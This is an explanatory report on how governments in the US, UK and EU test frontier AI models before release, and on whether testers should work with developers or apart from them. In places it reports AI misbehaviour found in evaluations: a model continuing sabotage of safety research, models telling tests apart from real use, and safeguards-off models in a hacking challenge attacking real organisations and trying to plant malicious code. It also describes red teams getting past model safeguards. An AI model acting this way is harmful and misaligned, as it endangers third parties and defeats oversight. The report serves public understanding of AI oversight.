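# Should government testing of frontier AI models before release be integrated with developers or separate from them?

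## What is government pre-deployment testing, and how close can the tester be to the developer?

In government pre-deployment testing, public officials examine an advanced AI model before its developer releases it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a testing body in the US Commerce Department (the US center) do this testing under voluntary agreements with AI companies. They look for abilities that affect national security, such as hacking or helping with biological and chemical weapons. UK AISI also looks for signs that a model would work against the people who run it.

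Testing is separate when the testing body has its own premises, staff, funding, methods and judgement, and integrated when it shares some of these with the developer.

### Frontier models and deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no natural technical boundary, so lawmakers have had to pick one. California's law on large AI developers, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later rounds of training. The US federal government's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead reserves the label "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A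 developer can work out its computing total before training starts, but only a test can settle whether a model passes the cyber threshold. Under the federal definition, some testing therefore has to happen before anyone knows whether the model is covered.

The meaning of "pre-deployment" also varies between rules. Under the California law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside evaluator does not count, nor does use by the company's own staff. The law covers internal use separately, requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. The federal order uses a different cutoff, offering the government access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other "trusted partners", which may be well before the public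 gets it.

Pre-deployment testing here means testing a model before its developer releases it outside the company. By then, the developer may already be using the model internally to write code or do research. OpenAI's *path to astra*, which discusses a model with exceptional hacking ability, therefore calls for safeguards during development as well as before deployment.

### What a test consists of

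NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. The aims of these tests vary.

A capability test measures what a model can do. UK AISI built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", for models to break into and take over. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is good evidence about small, weakly defended networks but poor evidence about well-guarded ones.

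A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past the refusals and filters that a company has put on its model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article, follows UK AISI's red team, whose staff play the attacker. They took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The team shares its findings with the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. The institute had found weaknesses in every system it tested, so the effort needed to get past the safeguards is more informative than a pass or fail. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request.

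Some tests examine how a model behaves when it works on its own. UK AISI put four Claude models, two of them pre-release versions, into 297 scenarios in which they worked as research agents inside an AI company. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that none of them started any sabotage unprompted. The testers also gave them half-finished jobs in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. But all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when the testers prompted them to, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

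All of these results depend on which checkpoint the testers receive. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one AISI had received solved it in 3. Testers who see only an early checkpoint may measure a weaker model than the one customers get.

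They also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Part of this is letting the model work for longer. In the same research, UK AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

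Safeguards get in the way of elicitation, because when a model refuses to write an attack, testers learn little about whether it could. Testers therefore ask for a safeguards-off version, a copy with its refusals and filters reduced or removed. Developers frequently supply these to the US center, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses the center. Such copies need careful handling. In July 2026 UK AISI ran a hacking challenge to measure models' capabilities, with the developers' cyber filters off and the internet open. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of 122 runs the models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project.

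The last basic term is access. Black-box access lets a tester only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also covers the model's internal workings, such as its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a grey-box level between them, at which testers see some internals and can retrain the model on their own data. It classes access to checkpoints and safeguards-off versions as black-box, because the tester still only sends inputs and reads outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to source code, training data and the company's own test results. It describes everything beyond black-box access as highly limited in practice and dependent on the developer's discretion.

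### The separate choices

A government that sets up a testing programme makes at least eight decisions about whether to integrate testing with developers or keep it separate, and it can choose differently on each.

| Choice | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Where do the testers work? | Government offices; visits to the developer; a permanent desk there |
| What can they see? | The released product; an unreleased model from outside; its internal workings; the company's code and records |
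| Who employs them? | The government; a private body; the developer |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers; the industry through fees; the developer directly |
| Who designs the tests? | The government; the developer; both together |
| Who judges the results? | The government; a private body; the developer |
| Who controls publication? | The testers; their superiors in government; the developer |
| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing binding; fixes the developer chooses to make; a delayed or forbidden release |

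Other industries mix these answers freely. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes and split each audit into three jobs: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In cybersecurity audits of nuclear power, everyone has a hand in developing the audit, the public body and the firm's own staff both collect evidence, and the public body alone judges it. That regime is integrated at the start and separate at the end. (The study records who does what. It did not measure which regimes work best.)

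Testers' location also does not determine how much of a model they can examine. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer some white-box tools over a remote connection while keeping the model on its own servers, so a tester in a government office could in principle see more than one at the developer's office with only black-box access.

A tester can depend on developers without being paid by them. METR, a private non-profit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies for its work. But NPR reports that METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with these companies, because they give it access to unreleased models and free use of computing power. A publicly funded government tester could have the same incentive if its access depended on developers' goodwill.

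Separating the tester from the developer also does not guarantee that the public learns anything. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government's voluntary testing framework, final since August, was still unpublished. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the US center had stopped publishing its research and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

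Under the US order, the testing provisions cannot be read as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. The order therefore would not stop a developer from releasing a model that did very badly in a federal test, whether the testers worked inside the company or separately from it.

### Five arrangements

In practice, the choices tend to be made together. Five combinations recur in the debate, ordered here roughly from most separate to most integrated.

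In the most separate arrangement, a government tests only released models, so it needs nobody's permission and has no unreleased secrets to protect. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the US center's current name, reports that the center did this with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose developer published its weights (the numbers that make up the model) in June 2026. The drawback is that a model may cause harm before it is tested. With a closed commercial product, the public version's filters also hide its full ability, and limits on use can leave testers with too few runs for a reliable result. An open-weight model like GLM-5.2 is easier to test because anyone can download it and examine its internals.

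A separate agency can get the model sooner by negotiating early access. The developer agrees to hand over a version before release, and the agency keeps its own staff and methods. Much of the US center's work with American companies takes this form, as does much of UK AISI's. But a company can also decline to give access. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

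In joint testing, government and developer staff share methods and results, and may work on the safeguards together. The US center's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI already covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. AISI lists a similar collaboration with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards. The same agency can therefore be a separate examiner at one time and a research partner at another. The British and American bodies have also tested models jointly with each other, but "joint" in that sense doesn't indicate how close either was to the developer.

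Resident government inspectors are even closer to the developer, at least physically. They work for the government but are posted permanently at the firm, as in nuclear power and banking, and see its work from day to day. The nearest equivalent at AI companies has been the embedded evaluator, an outsider with access close to an employee's, who so far has usually come from a private organisation.

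The last arrangement is delegated testing, in which the developer or a private body does the testing on the government's behalf. Stein and colleagues found this with radio-frequency devices in the US, where private auditors collect and judge the evidence and the public body supervises the auditors. California's law comes close to this for AI, since large developers assess their own models for catastrophic risk and publish summaries of the assessments when they release the models. Delegation to the developer itself is the fully integrated case, but a private laboratory with a government contract may have less to do with the developer than a resident inspector does, so the ordering is only approximate here.

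### Four standards of comparison

Speed is how long it takes to get from a tester's first access to a result that someone can act on, and whether that result arrives before the company decides to release the model. It conflicts with technical quality because new tests, repeat runs and debugging take weeks, and companies have launch dates. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. More time also has a drawback, because the model may change during testing.

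Technical quality is how accurately a test describes the model, without missing dangerous abilities that exist or reporting ones that do not. It depends on skilled staff, computing power and specialist knowledge, which are divided between government and the companies. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) quotes a Georgetown analyst who says that the US center lacks the companies' staff and computing power, and a Microsoft executive who says that the center brings national security expertise. Improving quality can make testing less independent, because the people who know most about frontier models have often worked at the companies that make them.

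Access covers both the model and information about it, from black-box queries to training data and internal test results. Deeper access delays testing because it requires legal agreements and security measures that take time to set up. Access also reduces the tester's independence when the developer is free to withdraw it.

Stein and colleagues define independence as the absence of conflicts of interest, such as those that arise when a firm selects or pays its own examiner. Independence can slow testing because an independent body may have to hire staff and develop tools and knowledge that the developer already has. It can lower the quality of testing, because an outsider may understand the model less well, but it can also raise it, because private auditors with conflicts of interest tend to produce worse audits.

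## How does the United States test frontier models before release?

The United States has two voluntary programmes for testing frontier models before release. In the older one, the US center tests models under agreements with individual developers. In the newer one, set up in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. In September 2026, six companies also signed an accord with the White House promising to hire outside auditors.

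### The US center and its agreements

The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under an executive order from President Biden. It formed partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* includes a Commerce Department statement complaining of past censorship and regulation under the guise of national security.

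The testing changed little. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the center continued to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made it the lead on national security assessments. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the center then took its present name, CAISSI.

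On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements. These agreements allow it to test a model before public release, often with safeguards off, test it again after release, and do research with the developer.

The agreements NIST announced have two features that a private evaluator would find hard to match. They support testing in classified environments, where officials can work with secret information about weapons or adversaries. They also let evaluators from other parts of government take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that the center convenes from several agencies. A weapons specialist from another department can therefore help judge whether a model's answer is dangerous.

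By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that developers had not yet released. The figure is hard to interpret because it may include tests done after release, and NIST gave no breakdown by depth or result. There is also little public evidence that the center has influenced products. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US center. This is weak evidence about the quality of the center's work, because some of its findings may be classified or shared only with the companies.

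Transformer notes that neither the companies nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to act on the center's results. The center also lacks permanent legal status, according to Tom's Hardware.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking ability. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, traces the June 2 executive order to that announcement.

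Section 3 of the White House order gave three departments 60 days to set up the new testing system: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA; and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses the US center, has only a consulting role.

The departments' first job was to develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of models' cyber capabilities. They also had to settle the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves this determination to the NSA director, who consults CISA, the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser and others in the Department of War. It clearly lets the NSA director set the threshold, but only implies that the director also decides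 whether a particular model has crossed it. The order doesn't list the Commerce Department or the developers among those to consult, although the agencies may share their assessments with the developers.

Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training models on its questions, but outside researchers then cannot check whether it measures hacking ability well.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework together with developers. It has three steps:

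1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property protect the model during this time. (An earlier version of the order had 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).)
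3. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners, who then get early access.

The last step is mainly for defence. Another part of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Operators that get a model early can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have the model.

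The last clause of Section 3 of the order rules out using the section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued in June that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway. The order does not invoke any existing statute that would allow one, and Congress has not passed a new law that would.

The order is narrower than the center's agreements. Its section 3 covers only cyber capabilities, so testing for biological and chemical risks stays with the US center. The division between the two bodies is otherwise a little unclear. NIST describes the center's job as leading unclassified evaluations, which would leave classified testing to the NSA and others, but the May agreements also support testing in classified environments.

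### The framework that nobody outside has read

A White House official said the departments had finished the framework by their August 1 deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

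The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The framework reportedly covers only the top products of American developers.

More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked in a letter for the framework's release (Ashley Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, made a freedom-of-information request in August and sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury on September 1. The group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). A White House spokesperson replied that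 officials would not broadcast material just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the main documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. In a letter of October 30 it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It did have to supply an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

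| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged internal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

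The 28 messages in the index told AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes. So the "joint" choice of partners seems to mean that developers submit customers and the government approves them. The earliest message is more than a month older than the finished framework, so officials were clearing partners before the rules were complete.

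In response to a request about the framework's legal authority, the government offered only one record, the draft order of May 24. In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons for secrecy.

There is a case for some secrecy. The Semafor column concedes that secret methods do not inspire confidence, and that nobody approves medicines or tests cars this way. But it says critics are wrong to imagine that the government is hiding a finished safety test, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. In its view, the framework is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on learning what new models can do, and some of that knowledge is valuable for cyberattack and defence. This is a good reason to keep test questions and results secret, but a weaker one for hiding the rules of participation.

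*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework also stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an agency such as UK AISI could lose access to the models, and it may not be allowed to read the framework.

### Is the programme really voluntary?

On June 12, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

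The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto system of involuntary licensing. The Center for American Progress, from a different political camp, agreed. It argued that OpenAI almost certainly knew what had happened to Anthropic, and that a request carries an implicit threat once the government has punished a competitor. It conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. It mainly objects to the absence of public rules, court review and a role for Congress.

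The evidence for a licensing system is strong for June and July but weaker afterwards. Both cases took place before the framework was complete, and OpenAI formally agreed to its delay. The Anthropic restrictions were also temporary. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes them to security fears, while Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* links them to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Still, a developer deciding whether to take part in a voluntary test now knows that the government can stop a release in other ways.

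Testing played a small role in these decisions. The US center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and the center's director was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the center was peripheral. The center was also peripheral to the GPT-5.6 decision. It had early access and technical staff but no power, and the officials with power do not seem to have relied much on its findings. Moving its testers closer to the companies would not have given it more influence.

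### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies that signed only partly overlap with those that have testing agreements. Microsoft has an agreement with the US center but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed, but NIST's May announcement does not name them.

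The accord has four layers. Each company will:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator;
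- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the concern about hacking to recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached external systems during tests.

Under the accord, as printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The auditor does not have to determine how capable the model is, or whether the controls were strong enough in the first place.

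The companies choose the auditor because the accord does not provide for a government-appointed one. There is also no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, though the signatories have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

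President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, finds no formal mechanism for enforcing it. In WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), experts disagreed about the accord's value. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing as models become more capable. The companies had already taken or promised some of the accord's measures.

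On December 3 the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to hold the first meeting of its board committee on the accord, according to the White House statement reported by the broadcaster CNA. The published milestones include no promise to publish an audit and no date for the first one, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

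### Who is in charge

The task force is apparently the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its first meeting, in late October, was about how existing laws could apply to AI companies. So far it has worked on coordination and policy, and it does not test models itself.

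The US center has no permanent director. Chris Fall took over in April, after the White House removed his predecessor within days, and resigned three months later. Arvind Raman, who also heads NIST, then became acting director and was still in the role when the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) appeared in November. The administration has also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

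The center still writes guidance, though it has stopped publishing its assessments of models. NIST's news page lists a draft on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains by using AI. The public can comment on the draft until February 22, 2027. Such guidance could help government testers and private auditors use comparable methods.

### Where each part falls among the five arrangements

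| Part of the US system | Who tests or decides | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of released Chinese models | The US center | Testing of released models only |
| Agreements with five developers | The US center, with other agencies | Separate agency with early access; joint testing in shared research |
| Classified cyber benchmark | The NSA and other agencies | Separate agency with early access |
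| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government | Joint decision, but about distribution |
| External auditors under the accord | A private body hired by the developer | Closest to delegated testing |

Government officials can receive a model early and even test a version with its safeguards turned off, but no part of the US system stations inspectors permanently inside a company.

The accord fits the delegated arrangement only loosely, because the auditors report to a committee of the company's board and do not work on the government's behalf. The accord does not require anyone to send those reports to the US center, the NSA or the task force. Government officials can ask whether a company has hired its auditor, but they have no stated right to read the auditor's findings.

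### What is left for government testers?

A government may still need as many testers even if every large developer hires its own auditor, because the auditors will mostly check the company's controls rather than the model's capabilities. An auditor could truthfully report that all of a company's controls work as intended while the model is better at hacking than anyone had expected. A government test could also measure a model's hacking ability correctly without revealing that the company fails to monitor its own agents. The US center and the NSA concentrate on dangerous capabilities, and private auditors could add a check on the company's internal systems that these programmes do not clearly provide.

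Some work would stay with the government in any case. A private auditor cannot run a classified benchmark without the government's cooperation. American developers will not hire auditors for their Chinese competitors' models, which the US center also examines. Officials need evidence from someone who does not work for the company concerned when they consider export controls or choose who gets early access. The government needs to know what a model can do even if it never certifies the model as safe.

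A government tester can also compare companies. The center could give the same test to models from all five developers it has agreements with, whereas auditors using different methods could produce reports that nobody can rank. Doing this for every major release would require enough staff and computing power, which is a serious limit for a small office.

The government could also supervise the auditors, for instance by setting their methods or repeating a sample of their tests. Crowell & Moring reports that California passed laws in October 2026 creating a process for validating AI auditors. At the federal level, the center would be well suited to supervise them, because its mandate already includes voluntary agreements with both private evaluators and developers. But neither the accord nor the December milestones give it this job, so for now each company's board will have to judge the quality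 of its auditor.

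## How do Britain, the European Union and China test them?

Britain has one of the most experienced government testers of frontier models, but no law requires developers to give it a model. The European Union has such a law, but by late November 2026 it had not announced any tests under that law. China requires an assessment before a company launches a generative AI service to the public, but the assessment mostly checks for forbidden content.

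### Britain's testers

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. It is not a regulator and does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes.

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading AI companies, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says this helped the companies trust it. The institute needed their trust because it could offer useful testing but could not make anyone accept it.

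In February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, directs the institute towards weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and away from bias and freedom of speech. The institute works with the Home Office, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, so it can draw on their officials' knowledge of these subjects.

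The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The department that tests Anthropic's models therefore also wants the company as an economic partner, which gives the department some reason to avoid a public quarrel.

### What UK AISI does with its results

The AI Security Institute's early documents describe a modest role. The institute said in its founding paper of November 2023 that its tests do not aim to designate any system as safe. In a February 2024 account of its methods, it called its work a secondary check and left release decisions to the companies. It also keeps some details of the tests confidential. A year after its launch, it still held that the companies are ultimately responsible for the safety of their models.

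The institute passes its findings to the developer. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described voluntary work with British and American government testers to strengthen their safeguards. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, notes that the developers provided deep access to their systems for this work. OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some reports led to engineering fixes.

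The public sees less, though the institute publishes some individual evaluations and the Frontier AI Trends Report, which combines results from many models. The report is not meant to make policy recommendations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute has also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so outsiders can see much of how it runs tests even when it keeps the questions secret.

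### The complaints of 2024

At the Bletchley summit, leading companies backed the idea of governments testing models before release. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the big developers had still not let the institute do this, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that the idea was nice but very hard to put into practice.

Evaluators who did get access often found it too shallow. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed many of them and argues in *Safety first?* that it is very hard to tell whether a model has unforeseen abilities without knowing what is in its training data. Many evaluators also said existing evaluations suited companies better than regulators or the public.

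The institute's access then improved. Anthropic let it test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, and CEPA also lists agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. By May 2026 the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview directly, while the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

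### The American request of September 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, whose director, Henry de Zoete, then told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in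 *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month.

The request was for a delay rather than a ban, and de Zoete wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But if the American review takes most of the time before a launch, a delay can have much the same effect as a refusal.

On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said ministers had spent weeks working with the US government and the developers to keep early access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. It is unclear how much access the institute regained, because the announcement did not name every model (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*)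 and the reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Narayan was confident about the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Closer integration with the developers would probably not have prevented this dispute. The institute already had good relations with Anthropic, and the obstacle was reportedly another government. British officials working in Anthropic's offices could have lost access to the model in the same way.

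### Britain still has no legal right to a model

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have given it some independence from ministers.

Two years later the agreements were still voluntary. In October 2026 Narayan said the government would legislate wherever necessary, and officials were considering whether to require reports of serious AI incidents. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The reporting requirement might fall on the victims of an attack rather than on the AI companies.

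Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* describes a bill before Parliament that would ban artificial superintelligence and restrict its precursors. Alex Sobel, a backbench MP, introduced it without government sponsorship, and such bills rarely become law.

### The European Union's power to evaluate models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the legal power that UK AISI lacks. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

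*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information the office has already requested is not enough to tell. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then request access to the model through an interface (an API) or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that fails to provide access faces a fine.

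The detailed rules go much further than API. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that access may include:

- the model's weights and source code;
- the computers that host the model;
- tools to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds, so a developer could not comply by offering access too slow for serious testing. It can make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would help keep the test questions secret. In principle, EU evaluators could see as much as an embedded evaluator without depending on the developer's goodwill.

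The European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate AI models on its behalf. It can choose them from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through ordinary procurement. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared owners, managers, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto.

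This would be delegated testing, but with the government appointing the tester. Finding experts is difficult because many of the private evaluators who know frontier models best have recently worked with the developers, which counts against them under the rules.

It is also unclear how far Article 92 applies before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that the Commission has to wait until then. But developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and the implementing regulation lets the Commission issue an urgent order to keep a model off the market if it finds initial evidence of an infringement.

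### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

Under the EU system, developers and the evaluators they bring in are mainly responsible for testing before release. The details are in the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all.

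That chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats evaluations as integral to a model's entire lifecycle, so a single test at launch is not enough. One of its appendices requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

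Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has made reasonable efforts to find suitable evaluators and failed. The second exception could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce.

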